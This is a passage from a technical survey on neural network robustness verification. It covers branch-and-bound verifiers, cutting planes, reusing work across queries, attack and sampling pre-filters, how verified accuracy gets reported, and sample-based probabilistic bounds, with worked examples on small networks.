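| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 | 1.5 − 1.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 | −0.5 | split on x1 − x2 |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≤ 0 | 2.5 − x1 − x2 | 0.5 | closed |
| x1 + x2 ≥ 0 and x1 − x2 ≥ 0 | 2.5 − 2·x1 | 0.5 | closed |

If x1 + x2 is at most 0, the first ReLU outputs 0, only the second needs a chord, and the resulting bound is positive. If x1 + x2 is at least 0, the first ReLU passes its input through, but the second ReLU's chord still allows it to output 1 at (1, 1), where its true output is 0. The bound stays at −0.5 until the verifier splits the second ReLU too. With three leaves, the verifier then proves a query that interval bounds, linear bounds and zonotopes all left unknown.

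The same tree works for every radius between 0.833 and 1.25. Below 0.833, the root bound is already positive. At a radius of 1.3, the root bound is lowest along the edge x1 = 1.3. Running the network at (1.3, 0), a point on that edge, gives a margin of −0.1, so the search ends immediately with a counterexample.

Splitting the range of x1 also proves the query at radius 1. The half with x1 ≤ 0 has a bound of 1.17, which is positive, so that half is proved. The other half has a bound of −0.17, and splitting it again at x1 = 0.5 gives bounds of 0.7 and 0.1, which completes the proof. Input splitting suits networks with few inputs, such as the aircraft networks, which have five each. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so halving the range of one pixel hardly changes the bounds.

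Splitting on ReLUs always ends, because the network is linear once every ReLU is fixed, and a linear program can then find its exact minimum. How soon it ends depends on which ReLUs the verifier picks. Common heuristics estimate how much splitting each unstable ReLU would raise the bound, and pick the one with the highest estimate. The choice of which input to split also matters. If the verifier had cut x2 at zero instead of x1, the bound on both halves would have stayed at −0.17.

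Ordinary branch and bound computes a bound at every node on the path to a leaf, and most of these bounds are negative and show only that another split is needed. BMiner, the verifier in *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), skips some of these computations. It uses how fast the bound has been rising along a path to estimate how many more splits will make it positive, then fixes that many ReLUs at once. If it overshoots, it searches backwards for the first node with a positive bound. It still has to solve the cases that branch off along the way.

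On 500 queries about five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, BMiner was on average 17 to 29% faster, depending on the network, than α,β-CROWN, a leading branch-and-bound verifier. BMiner proved 373 queries within the 1,000-second limit, while α,β-CROWN proved 364. On some queries, overshooting made BMiner take up to 16.7% longer. Skipping is unlikely to save much more, because slightly more than half the nodes in a binary tree are leaves, and a proof has to close all of them.

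### Multipliers and cutting planes

A split adds a constraint, such as x1 + x2 ≥ 0, that holds throughout the new case. The back-substitution described in the previous section ignores this constraint and minimizes over the whole ball. This made no difference in the table above, because each minimum occurs at a point that belongs to its case, but in other problems it can make the split useless.

The one-input network has margin 0.25 + ReLU(x) − 0.5x for x between −1 and 1. Replacing the ReLU with a lower line of slope 0 or 1 gives a lower bound of −0.25 on the margin. Splitting the ReLU gives a margin of 0.25 − 0.5x for x ≤ 0 and 0.25 + 0.5x for x ≥ 0. Each expression still has a minimum of −0.25 over the full input range, but the first reaches it at x = 1 and the second at x = −1, which are both outside the case where the expression applies.

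β-CROWN, which Shiqi Wang and colleagues published in 2021, brings the constraint into the bound with a multiplier β, which must not be negative. For x ≤ 0, the term βx is negative or zero, so adding it to the margin gives a valid lower bound:

m(x) ≥ 0.25 + (β − 0.5)x.

With β = 0.5, x cancels out and the bound is 0.25. In the other case, the verifier subtracts βx and gets 0.25 in the same way. In this example, it could have shortened the range of x instead. It can't do that when the split ReLU is deep in the network and its input depends on every pixel, but it can still propagate the multiplier term back through the layers with the other terms.

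β-CROWN gives each split its own multiplier and improves all of them by gradient ascent, together with the slopes of α-CROWN. It can stop at any time, because every non-negative multiplier gives a valid bound. Since it needs no linear programming solver, a GPU can work on thousands of cases at once. The verifier α,β-CROWN combines the two methods. Its developers, in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), add that for smaller networks it also uses the mixed-integer encoding, with α-CROWN supplying the ranges l and u.

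Because gradient ascent doesn't always find the best slopes and multipliers, a split can occasionally lower the computed bound. Ren and colleagues measured how often this happens in α,β-CROWN. For four of their five networks, at least 97% of the paths through the trees had no drop in the bound. For a four-layer MNIST network the figure was 72%, partly because a single drop near the root affects every path that passes through it. Such drops slow verification but don't make it unsound, since a bound that holds for a case also holds for every part of it.

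Cutting planes are inequalities that tighten the relaxation without splitting. They remove part of the relaxed set, but no points that matter for the query. For example, adding ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ x1 + 1 from the previous section raises the root bound to 0.5, which makes the three-leaf tree unnecessary. Mixed-integer solvers generate cutting planes automatically, often in terms of the binary variables. GCP-CROWN adds cutting planes to bound propagation and gives each one a multiplier, as β-CROWN does for each split.

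A later method, BICCOS, derives cutting planes from cases the verifier has already proved safe. Suppose the verifier has shown that no counterexample has the first ReLU on and the second off. Every counterexample must then satisfy a1 + (1 − a2) ≤ 1. The only real inputs this inequality excludes are ones the verifier has already proved harmless. It also excludes fractional values such as a1 = 0.75 and a2 = 0.25, so it can raise the bound in cases where neither ReLU has been split.

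### Learning from failed branches

NeuralSAT, a verifier from George Mason University, draws logical conclusions from the cases it closes. In the report by Ladner and colleagues, its developers describe it as combining conflict-driven clause learning, the core technique of modern satisfiability solvers, with a component that bounds the network. Each ReLU has a true-or-false variable that represents whether it is on or off. The logical part chooses values for some of these variables, and the bounding part checks whether a counterexample could still exist under those choices. If none could, NeuralSAT closes the case and records the reason as a clause.

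Suppose the branch has ReLU 3 on, ReLU 7 off and ReLU 12 on, and the contradiction depends only on ReLUs 7 and 12. The clause is "ReLU 7 is on or ReLU 12 is off". It applies everywhere in the tree, including the half where ReLU 3 is off. Whenever the search later turns ReLU 7 off, it can immediately turn ReLU 12 off without computing a bound for the case where ReLU 12 is on.

The clause is useful here only because it leaves out ReLU 3. A clause that listed all three choices would rule out no other branch in the same tree, since every other branch differs from this one in at least one choice.

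### Why the number of cases explodes

Each split can double the number of open cases, so n unstable ReLUs can lead to 2^n cases. Good bounds close most cases long before every ReLU has been split, but the number of cases can still grow exponentially even when each part of the problem is easy.

Adding up the margins of 20 copies of the two-input network, each with its own two inputs, gives a network with 40 inputs and 40 unstable ReLUs. At radius 1, the true minimum of its margin is 20 × 0.5 = 10, so the network is far from misclassifying any input within that radius, but the root bound is 20 × (−0.5) = −10. Each copy contributes −0.5 to the bound until the verifier has split it far enough, and +0.5 after that, so the bound becomes positive only once at least 11 copies have been split far enough. Splitting one copy that far produces three leaves, so the tree needs at least 3^11 = 177,147 leaves,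 and every two copies added to the network triple that number. Adding the cutting plane above for each of the 20 copies proves the same query without any splits.

Tree sizes vary widely in practice. Ren and colleagues report a tree size of 163 for an MNIST network with two layers of 256 units and 2,535 for one with four such layers. Katz and colleagues also tried to prove properties of the aircraft networks over regions much larger than a robustness ball. Reluplex proved a property about intruders directly ahead for 42 networks, with 23,940 splits in three and a half hours. A property about distant, slow intruders took 1.5 million splits and 110 hours for 41 networks, and Reluplex timed out on the remaining four.

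A timeout, like any unknown result, is not evidence of vulnerability or robustness, but it leaves a partial proof. The closed cases contain no counterexample, and the lowest bound among the open cases is a valid lower bound on the margin. The number of open cases is a poor predictor of the time still needed, because any of them may close at the next split or require many more splits.

Timeouts are most common near the critical radius. The true minimum margin there is close to zero, so the verifier needs almost exact bounds in every leaf to prove robustness, and counterexamples just above the critical radius occupy only a tiny part of the ball. In *Exploring Solver-Level Warmstarting for Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Liu and colleagues (2026) deliberately placed many queries in this region. Of 798 queries about three small MNIST networks, 474 were unresolved after an hour. Most of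 the queries they expected to be violated also timed out, perhaps because their solver had no attack to find counterexamples quickly.

### Reusing work between queries

Verifiers usually process many similar queries, such as the same image at several radii during a binary search for the critical radius, or the same network on hundreds of images. Most start each query from scratch. Researchers have recently tried four ways of reusing work from earlier queries, with mixed results.

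In *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts*, Elsaleh, Davis and colleagues (2026) keep the clauses from closed branches and reuse them in later queries. If no counterexample in a ball has a certain combination of ReLUs on and off, none in a smaller ball with the same centre has it, so the clause stays valid when the radius shrinks, but it may fail when the radius grows. In the two-input network, the case where both ReLUs are on closes at radius 1 but contains the counterexample (1.3, 0) at radius 1.3. A proof at one radius also covers smaller radii, so the useful clauses come from larger radii where the verifier found a counterexample or ran out of time.

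They added this to Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, and used a satisfiability solver to check each new case against the stored clauses. On an MNIST network with two layers of 256 units, they searched for the critical radius of 1,000 images to within 0.001. The average time fell from 316 to 234 seconds, and the number of images they finished within the time limit rose from 160 to 185 out of 1,000. The verifier recorded 107 clauses per image on average, but inherited clauses closed a case or fixed a ReLU only about eight times.

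The speed-up was larger, at 1.92, for 491 queries about a network that certifies the safety of a spacecraft docking controller. These queries were too hard to solve in one piece, so the verifier split the input region in half after each timeout and reused all of the region's clauses in both halves. Reusing clauses helped little in a third application, where Elsaleh and colleagues searched for small sets of pixels that are enough to determine the classification of a traffic sign. Only 70 of 1,000 images produced any clauses to reuse, and for those the average set shrank from 848.5 to 844.2 pixels.

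Bosman and colleagues reuse more of the earlier run. They write each query as a mixed-integer program and solve it with SYMPHONY, an open-source solver that can restart from the search tree and cutting planes of a previous problem. If the new query differs only in its radius, the weights in the program stay the same and much of the old tree still applies. But if the radius grows, the old bounds and cutting planes may no longer hold, and the solver may have to reopen cases it had already closed.

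When the network was robust at both radii, warm starts cut the average time by 89 to 97%, and for one network it fell from 538 to 16 seconds. Warm starts from a neighbouring radius also settled 191 queries that had previously timed out. When both radii had counterexamples, warm starts raised the average from 142 to 731 seconds and slowed 116 of 120 runs. A tree from an earlier search apparently does little to help the solver find a counterexample.

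Warm-starting from a different image also helped, with average savings of 82 to 96%. Warm-starting from a different network saved 64% on average, mostly on queries that had previously timed out, but 43 of 133 runs became slower. All these savings are relative to SYMPHONY without a warm start. Bosman and colleagues caution that this baseline is not state of the art, because it lacks the attacks and tight bound propagation of modern verifiers. Reusing an old tree saves less when the verifier already closes most cases quickly.

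Proof sharing applies to incomplete verifiers, which have no search tree to reuse. In a method that Fischer and colleagues introduced in 2022, the verifier computes a box of values at a middle layer and proves that every point in it leads to the correct class. This box serves as a template. If a later query's box at the same layer fits inside the template, the verifier has proved that query and can skip the remaining layers.

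*Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* by Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) shows when proof sharing reduces computation. If a fraction ρ of the queries fits a template at layer k of an L-layer network, the method saves a fraction ρ(L − k)/L of the work, minus the work of making the templates and checking each query against them. With a template at layer 3 of 7 and half the queries fitting, the saving is at most 29%. Templates at early layers would save more for each query that fits, but few queries fit them.

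A template must be large enough to contain many queries but small enough to be provable. Any ReLU that is unstable in one of the queries is also unstable in a template that contains it. If each query makes different ReLUs unstable, a template for all of them has so many unstable ReLUs that its bounds become too loose for a proof. Das and colleagues therefore measured the share of ReLUs that stay stable across most queries. Where it was low, few queries fitted. But the boxes also rarely fitted on CIFAR-10 networks with ordinary or adversarial training, even though many ReLUs in the early layers were stable across queries.

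They tested templates on queries that let an attacker change a few pixels by any amount, with 75,000 queries for each of ten images per network. Placing one template at each of two fixed layers, as in earlier work, made verification up to 1.9 times faster on some networks, but 1 to 14% slower where few queries fitted a template. Their method, FastCert, first tries 200 queries per image to estimate the savings, then chooses the layers and the number of templates, or uses none. It was on average 1.13 times as fast as the fixed placement, and it cut the average slowdown from 10.1% to 1.6% in cases where templates could not help. The largest speedup over verification without templates was 2.1 times, on an MNIST network with certified training. On ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 networks, no queries fitted a template.

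Tzour-Shaday and Drachsler-Cohen verify several balls together while keeping the verification complete. Enclosing the balls of similar images in one large box does not work. Even the two most similar MNIST test images differ by 0.33 in some pixel, several times the usual radius, and the space between them contains many inputs that resemble neither. In one test, using a single box proved at most two images robust in ten hours.

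Their verifier, BaVerLy, instead joins the balls at a middle layer, where the network already represents images of the same class similarly. It computes the ranges for each ball separately up to that layer, then writes a single mixed-integer program for the remaining layers, with one binary variable per ball. Exactly one of these variables must be 1, and it restricts the values at the middle layer to the ranges of its ball. If the program has no solution, this proves every ball in the batch robust. If it has a solution, the variable equal to 1 identifies the suspect ball. The solution may use values that no real input produces, so BaVerLy checks that ball alone on the whole network and continues with the rest.

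The verifier batches images that activate nearly the same ReLUs, because a ReLU that is on for one image and off for another becomes unstable when their perturbation balls are joined. It learns the best batch size as it runs by tracking how many balls per second it has verified at each size.

On sets of 100 images of the same class, BaVerLy was on average 2.3 times as fast as MIPVerify running on one image at a time. In the best case, the time fell from 23.6 to 5.8 hours. On the first 100 test images of mixed classes, where similar images are rarer, it was 1.4 to 2.6 times as fast. The largest network had 7,144 ReLUs and was tested on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.001, about a quarter of one brightness level. At larger radii, each ball has more unstable ReLUs of its own. The comparison does not include verifiers that run branch and bound on a GPU.

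## Sampling and attacks run before the verifier

A full branch-and-bound search can take hours, while running a network on one input usually takes a fraction of a second. Many verifiers therefore begin by looking for a counterexample, using random samples or an attack. If they find none, they compute quick bounds on the margin and start the full search only if those bounds are too loose. A quick step that settles or removes queries in advance is called a pre-filter, and the queries it leaves for the verifier are called candidates.

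Ladner and colleagues describe SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal entry in the 2026 verification competition, as an attack followed by CROWN and α-CROWN, with no case splitting. In the main track, its attack found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the 1,182 found by the winner, α,β-CROWN. Its bounds proved 544 queries, only 27% as many as α,β-CROWN's 1,982. SuperSimple had results for 17 benchmarks, and α,β-CROWN had results for 24.

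Running an attack first saves time if the fraction of queries it settles, multiplied by the average time the verifier would have spent on them, exceeds the time the attack takes per query. Suppose an attack takes one second per query and finds counterexamples for 300 of 900 queries, each of which would have taken the verifier 100 seconds. The attack then takes 15 minutes in total and saves more than eight hours of verification. It saves no time on robust inputs, because the verifier still has to produce the proof.

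Fast bounds can also filter queries by proving some of them before a slower verifier runs, as in the cascade of verifiers by Maleki and colleagues. In a second MNIST experiment, at radius 0.1, a linear relaxation proved 82% of inputs robust. Only the other 18% went to a semidefinite verifier that needed 329 minutes per input, so the average over all inputs fell to 59 minutes. Maleki and colleagues also ran an attack, which succeeded on 12% of inputs, but they did not use it to skip queries. Since a sound verifier never proves a vulnerable input robust, those 12% must have been among the 18% that went to the slow verifier. Removing them first would have left 6% and cut the average to about 20 minutes, if the slow verifier takes equally long on every input.

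The search for counterexamples can also guide the order in which the verifier works. In *Eager Falsification for Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, Guo, Wan and colleagues (2021) divide a query into independent subproblems and start with the ones most likely to contain a counterexample. The query ends as soon as the verifier finds one. The order matters less for a robust input, because the verifier has to work through every subproblem.

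### Random samples

The simplest pre-filter draws points uniformly from the ball and runs the network on each. Khedr, Ferlez and Shoukry (2020) built this step into a complete verifier, *PEREGRiNN*. If any sampled point gives an unsafe output, the verifier returns that point and stops. Otherwise it starts a full search that fixes ReLUs one at a time. Sampling uniformly from an L-infinity ball is easy because each coordinate can be drawn independently, but PEREGRiNN also accepts input sets with slanted sides and uses a sampling library for those. Its ablation experiments varied how it guides the search and picks ReLUs but always kept the sampling step, so they do not show how many queries sampling resolves.

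If a share p of the ball's volume consists of counterexamples, n independent samples all miss with probability (1 − p)^n. The two-input network, whose margin is 2.5 − ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), has a critical radius of 1.25. At radius 1.3, the counterexamples form a strip along the right-hand edge of the square, where x1 is at least 1.25, plus a tiny triangle at each end of the strip. Their total area is 0.1325 and the square's area is 6.76, so p is about 2.0%.

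| Radius | Share of the ball that violates | Chance that 100 samples all miss | Samples for a 95% chance of a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 2.0% | 14% | about 150 |
| 1.26 | 0.4% | 67% | about 750 |
| 1.251 | 0.04% | 96% | about 7,500 |

Close to the critical radius, the strip's width is the difference between the radius and 1.25, so more samples are needed as the radius approaches 1.25. Sampling is therefore least reliable near the critical radius, where verifiers also tend to time out.

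When a network has many inputs, sampling can fail even far above the critical radius. Suppose the margin is a linear function of 784 pixels, each with a weight of 1 or −1. The worst perturbation moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction and lowers the margin by 784ε. In a uniform random perturbation, most of the changes cancel. Each pixel's change has a standard deviation of ε/√3, so the change in the margin has a standard deviation of √784 · ε/√3, or about 16ε.

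Suppose the margin at the centre is 100ε. The input is badly vulnerable, since the critical radius is only about an eighth of ε. But a random sample finds an adversarial example only if it lowers the margin by more than six standard deviations, which happens about three times in ten billion. Sampling only the corners of the ball, where every pixel changes by the full ε, raises the standard deviation to 28ε and the chance of finding an adversarial example to about two in ten thousand. A hundred corner samples would still all fail to find one 98% of the time.

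Spreading the samples more evenly does not solve this problem. Latin hypercube sampling divides each input's range into as many slices as there are samples and puts one sample in each slice. This covers every pixel's range well, but each sample taken alone is still a uniform random point in the ball. The probability that 100 such samples include a counterexample is therefore at most 100 times three in ten billion, or three in 100 million.

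### Projected gradient descent

Attacks avoid this problem by using the network's gradient, which gives the effect on the margin of a small change to each input coordinate. The standard attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Madry and colleagues popularised in 2018 as a way to train robust networks. For an L-infinity ball it works as follows:

1. Pick a starting point in the ball, usually at random.
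2. Compute the gradient of the margin at the current point.
3. Move every coordinate by a fixed step size in the direction that lowers the margin. A coordinate with zero gradient stays where it is.
4. Return any coordinate that is now more than ε from its original value to the nearest allowed value. This is the projection. For images, also keep every pixel within the valid brightness range.
5. Run the network on the new point. If the margin is zero or negative, stop and return the point as a counterexample. Otherwise go back to step 2.
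6. After a set number of steps without success, restart from a new point or give up.

Some versions follow the gradient of the training loss instead of the gradient of the margin. Either way, one step takes about as much computation as a few runs of the network.

For example, suppose PGD starts at (0.2, 0.1) on the two-input network, with radius 1.3 and a step size of 0.4. Both ReLUs are on, so the margin is 2.5 − 2·x1, and the attack lowers it by raising x1. It moves x1 to 0.6, then to 1.0, then to 1.4, which the projection pulls back to 1.3. At (1.3, 0.1) the margin is −0.1, so PGD has found a counterexample in three steps.

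PGD finds no counterexample when it starts from (−0.6, 0.1). Both ReLUs are off there, the margin is a constant 2.5, and the gradient is zero, so the attack never moves. This flat region covers a quarter of the square. PGD reaches a counterexample within seven steps from anywhere else in the square, so the probability that five random starts all fail is (1/4)^5, or about 0.1%. The probability is the same at radius 1.26, where 100 random samples would miss every counterexample 67% of the time. The width of the strip of counterexamples hardly affects PGD, because PGD follows the gradient to the strip.

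On the linear margin with 784 pixels, PGD reaches the worst corner in one step. The gradient equals the weights, so a step of size ε from the centre moves every pixel by ε in the direction that lowers the margin.

Real networks are nonlinear and high-dimensional, and PGD can end at a point where no small step helps although a counterexample exists elsewhere in the ball. Ladner and colleagues include a benchmark whose designers planted counterexamples that PGD struggles to find. The history of defences against adversarial examples is another reason not to trust failed attacks as evidence of robustness. *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability* (Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues, 2018) points out that researchers had found most proposed defences ineffective. Nobody could be certain that the defences that had withstood known attacks would withstand others.

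### What a hit and a miss prove

A checked counterexample proves that the network is not robust in the queried region, whether it came from PGD, random sampling or a guess. A failed search doesn't prove robustness, because it may have missed a counterexample. If random sampling finds none, the result supports at most a statistical claim about how much of the ball the network misclassifies.

This asymmetry makes it safe to run an unreliable search before a sound verifier. If the search removes only queries with checked counterexamples, it never removes one that a sound verifier could have proved. The remaining queries go to the verifier, which has to prove or refute them on its own. Each proof covers one network, one input and one radius, so it remains valid whatever happened to the other queries.

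The pre-filter therefore cannot create a false proof or rule out a valid one. It can change how many proofs the verifier finds if all queries share a time budget, because time saved on vulnerable inputs can go to harder ones. With a fixed time limit per query, a deterministic verifier proves the same inputs robust with or without the pre-filter.

The argument depends on four steps, each of which can go wrong: treating inputs as undecided when sampling and attacks find no counterexample, counting inputs removed before verification as failures, checking the counterexamples, and fixing the inputs and radii in advance.

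### Misses counted as robust

SobolBox, which Sarthak Das of the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar entered in the 2026 competition, reports "unsat" based on failed searches. It treats the network as a black box, running it on chosen inputs and using only its outputs.

According to Das's description in the report by Ladner and colleagues, SobolBox first tests points from a Sobol sequence, which fill the input set more evenly than random points do. If one of them violates the property, SobolBox returns it. Otherwise it starts from the points with the most extreme outputs and searches for inputs that make those outputs more extreme. It uses particle swarm optimisation, in which a group of points moves through the whole input set, and L-BFGS-B, which searches for an optimum near a single point. It also looks for counterexamples close to the optima it finds.

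SobolBox uses the lowest and highest values found for each output as that output's range. It then uses Z3, a general-purpose logic solver, to check whether any outputs within these ranges could violate the property. If Z3 finds that none could, SobolBox returns "unsat".

The logical step is correct, but the ranges it starts from are too narrow. A search finds a range that lies inside the true range of outputs, so its errors can produce a false proof, whereas a sound verifier's range contains the true one, so its errors only make it miss proofs. For the two-input network at radius 1.3, the true margin runs from −0.1 to 2.5. Interval bounds give a minimum of −2.7, which leaves the query unknown. If 100 random samples all miss the strip of counterexamples, the lowest sampled margin is positive, and the same reasoning would lead to the false conclusion that the network is robust. An optimiser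 started from the best sample would probably correct the mistake here, since the margin slopes down towards the edge, but in a larger network it may stop at a local minimum.

Das calls SobolBox's "unsat" answers "high-confidence but unsound". For problems with binary inputs and outputs, SobolBox uses a different search and never returns "unsat", because a random search cannot prove that the property holds everywhere.

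In the main track of the 2026 competition, SobolBox returned "sat" 355 times and "unsat" 204 times. Ladner and colleagues list two of its answers in a single category for incorrect results and missing counterexamples, so the listing does not show whether any of the "unsat" answers were false.

At most two errors is a good record for such a tool, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. The organisers count an "unsat" answer as wrong only when another tool submits a valid counterexample, so a false answer goes unnoticed if every tool misses the counterexample. SobolBox also competed mostly where searching works best, since six of its eleven benchmarks have at most 30 inputs. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150, so answering "unsat" raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above about 94%. Answering without certainty may therefore be reasonable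 in a competition, but it does not prove any of the 204 answers.

An earlier tool used the same logic with fewer safeguards. *BoxRL-NNV* (Sarthak Das, 2025) describes a program that draws 20 Latin hypercube samples per input, improves the most promising ones with L-BFGS-B, and returns "holds" if the resulting ranges exclude a violation. It was run 50 times on the aircraft collision-avoidance networks, with 100 samples per run because the networks have five inputs, and returned "holds" about 20 times. The program is fast, completing all 50 runs in just over five minutes on ordinary hardware, but the paper does not compare its answers with known results, so the experiment does not show how often they are right.

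The same mistake can occur without any special tool. If an attack fails on 60% of test inputs, robust accuracy is at most 60%. Reporting 60% as the robust accuracy treats each failed attack as proof that the input has no adversarial example.

### Removed inputs dropped from the total

Suppose a test set has 1,000 inputs and the network classifies 900 of them correctly. An attack finds counterexamples for 300 of these, which leaves 600 for the verifier. The verifier proves 450 robust and times out on the other 150.

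Verified accuracy is 450 out of 1,000, or 45%. The upper bound on robust accuracy is 60%, because the 150 unresolved inputs may all be robust. The verifier proved 450 of the 600 candidates robust, and a paper could report that 75% as its success rate.

If a weak sampler replaces the attack and finds counterexamples for only 100 inputs, the verifier receives 800 candidates, including 200 vulnerable inputs that the attack would have removed. If the verifier refutes all 200, we know just as much about the network as before, but the share of candidates it proves robust falls to 56%.

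| | Strong attack | Weak sampler | No pre-filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs the pre-filter removes | 300 | 100 | 0 |
| Candidates | 600 | 800 | 900 |
| Candidates the verifier refutes | 0 | 200 | 300 |
| Candidates the verifier proves | 450 | 450 | 450 |
| Timeouts | 150 | 150 | 150 |
| Verified accuracy | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| Upper bound on robust accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Proved share of candidates | 75% | 56% | 50% |

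A weak pre-filter matters if the verifier is slow at finding counterexamples. If the verifier refuted only 50 of the 200 and timed out on the rest, the upper bound on robust accuracy would rise from 60% to 75%, while verified accuracy would stay at 45%.

Timeouts also belong in the total. Xiao and colleagues set a time limit for each input and count a timeout as a failure. They note that a highly robust network can have low verified accuracy because verification is too slow. For one adversarially trained MNIST network, the verifier proved only 19 of the first 100 images robust with a limit of one hour per image. After they changed the training to push many weights to zero, it proved 89.13% robust with a limit of two minutes per image. Some of that gain may come from greater robustness, but the average solving time also fell from about 50 minutes to 12 seconds.

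Sometimes proofs and attacks together leave few or no inputs undecided. Maleki and colleagues proved 88% of inputs robust for each of two MNIST networks. PGD succeeded on 12% of inputs for the network on which the linear relaxation had proved 82%, so that network's robust accuracy is 88%. PGD succeeded on 10% for the other, so its robust accuracy is between 88% and 90%.

*FocusBranch* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) reports both the number of proofs and their share of candidates. Its verifier lets an attacker change a limited number of pixels by any amount, so the radius is the number of pixels the attacker may change. A 28 × 28 image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels. FocusBranch groups these sets, computes linear bounds for each group, and splits the groups whose bounds are too loose. It sends groups it cannot split further to a mixed-integer solver.

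FocusBranch also uses sampling to plan its search. Before the search begins, it computes bounds for randomly chosen groups to estimate how often they succeed and how long they take, then picks the plan with the shortest estimated running time. A misleading sample can waste time, but it cannot cause a false proof, because FocusBranch still has to cover every choice of pixels.

Deng and colleagues run the verifier only on candidates, the images with no known counterexample. The table gives the results for one MNIST network, which classified all 100 test images correctly. With 100 images, the number of proofs is also the verified accuracy in percent, and the number of candidates is an upper bound on the robust accuracy.

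| Changed pixels | Candidates | Proved | Proved share of candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 90 | 90 | 100% |
| 4 | 72 | 70 | 97.2% |
| 5 | 57 | 52 | 91.2% |
| 6 | 46 | 29 | 63.0% |

Robust accuracy is exactly 90% at three pixels and between 29% and 46% at six. The share of candidates verified greatly understates the decline. From three pixels to five, it falls by only 9 percentage points, while verified accuracy falls by 38. The attack removes more images as the number of changed pixels grows, and the share excludes those images.

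Deng and colleagues' summary figures also report results as a share of candidates. On fully connected networks at five pixels, they report that FocusBranch verified 87.2% of candidates, or 367 of 421. The six networks were each tested on 100 images, so verified accuracy averages 61%.

The share of candidates proved is still a fair way to compare two verifiers on the same candidates. At six pixels on the network above, FocusBranch proved 29 of the 46 candidates, and the strongest competing verifier proved 13. Solving times are harder to compare, because Deng and colleagues average each verifier's time over only the images it proved. The averages of 54 and 257 seconds therefore cover different sets of images and leave out the timeouts.

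The share of candidates proved robust is rarely comparable across papers, because papers define "candidate" differently. In *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, Müller, Serre and colleagues (2021) count every correctly classified image as a candidate, without running an attack first. Their verifier, GPUPoly, proved 229 of 356 candidates robust for a 34-layer CIFAR-10 network. That is 64%, almost the same as FocusBranch's 63% at six pixels, but the 356 candidates came from 1,000 images, so verified accuracy was only 22.9%. For an MNIST network with 9,844 candidates among 10,000 images, GPUPoly proved 7,291 robust. The share of candidates proved (74%) is close to verified accuracy (73%) for this network because it misclassified so few images.

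### Counterexamples that fail a check

A pre-filter can also remove an input by mistake. An attack may return a point slightly outside the ball or an image with pixel values outside the valid range. It may also have run on a converted copy of the network that behaves slightly differently from the original. Checking for such errors takes one run of the original network on the returned point and a comparison of that point with the limits of the ball.

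A verifier that skips the check can submit invalid counterexamples. In the 2026 competition, the verifier Agate had a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out its counterexamples, which made them invalid. Ladner and colleagues list 955 of its answers as incorrect or lacking a counterexample, and it finished last with a score of zero. The organisers rerun the network on every submitted counterexample and require each one to lie exactly within the input set. A separate rule covers counterexamples so close to the decision boundary that the result depends on rounding.

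An invalid counterexample does not affect the proofs, but it can make the upper bound on robust accuracy too low. In the example with 1,000 inputs, suppose 30 of the attack's 300 counterexamples are invalid. The 450 proofs still hold, so verified accuracy is at least 45%, and it might have been higher if the verifier had received those 30 inputs. But the 30 inputs may all be robust, so robust accuracy could be as high as 63%, above the reported upper bound of 60%.

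Deng and colleagues obtained their counterexamples in two ways. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar collection of clothing pictures, they ran the σ-zero attack, which looks for misclassified images with as few changed pixels as possible. For each image, they recorded the fewest changed pixels in any known counterexample and skipped every query that allowed at least that many. This is valid because a counterexample that changes four pixels also lies in the ball that allows six.

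For their CIFAR-10 network, they took the counterexample results from an earlier paper. σ-zero counts each of a pixel's three colour values separately, whereas their queries count whole pixels. The network classified nine of the ten images correctly. At three pixels, the earlier results eliminated four of these, leaving five candidates, and FocusBranch proved four of the five robust.

The description of the experiments does not mention a separate check of the counterexamples. There is no particular reason to doubt them, since σ-zero finds counterexamples by running the network. If a few were invalid, the 46% upper bound at six pixels would be too low, but the 29 proofs would be unaffected.

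### Inputs and radii chosen after the pre-filter has run

A pre-filter can also affect which queries researchers run. Suppose they replace every correctly classified input that the attack breaks with a new one, and continue until they have 1,000 survivors. If the new inputs resemble the old ones, the verifier will prove about 75% of them, as in the example above. They could truthfully report 750 proofs for 1,000 inputs, but the network's verified accuracy on ordinary test inputs would still be 45%, or 50% if they count only the inputs it classifies correctly.

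Choosing the radius after seeing the attack's results has a similar effect, since it can make the same verifier look perfect or mediocre. For the MNIST network in the table above, the verifier proved 100% of candidates at three pixels and 63% at six. Deng and colleagues report all four settings.

A binary search for each input's critical radius can use attack results to choose which radius to try next. This does not bias the result, because the search keeps every input and reports a lower and an upper bound on each critical radius. It would be misleading only if the report counted proofs from different radii as verified accuracy at a single radius.

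## Probabilistic guarantees from samples

Random samples that contain no counterexample leave a query undecided, but they do limit how much of the ball can consist of counterexamples.

### What a clean sample shows

If a share p of the ball violates the property, n random samples all miss it with probability (1 − p)^n, which is at most e^(−np). If p were ln(1/δ)/n or more, this would happen with probability at most δ. A run without a violation therefore supports the claim

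p < ln(1/δ)/n, with confidence 1 − δ.

For 99% confidence, δ is 0.01 and ln(1/δ) is 4.6, so 10,000 samples without a violation show that less than 0.046% of the ball violates the property. The 99% means that, for any network, at most one run in a hundred leads to a false claim of this kind, not that the network has a 99% probability of being robust.

The bound does not depend on the number of inputs or layers, so it works for any network that we can run often enough. Raising the confidence takes relatively few extra samples. To keep the total risk of error at 1% over 1,000 queries, we can set δ to 0.00001 for each, which takes only 2.5 times as many samples as setting it to 0.01. Making the bound on the share 1,000 times smaller, however, takes 1,000 times as many samples.

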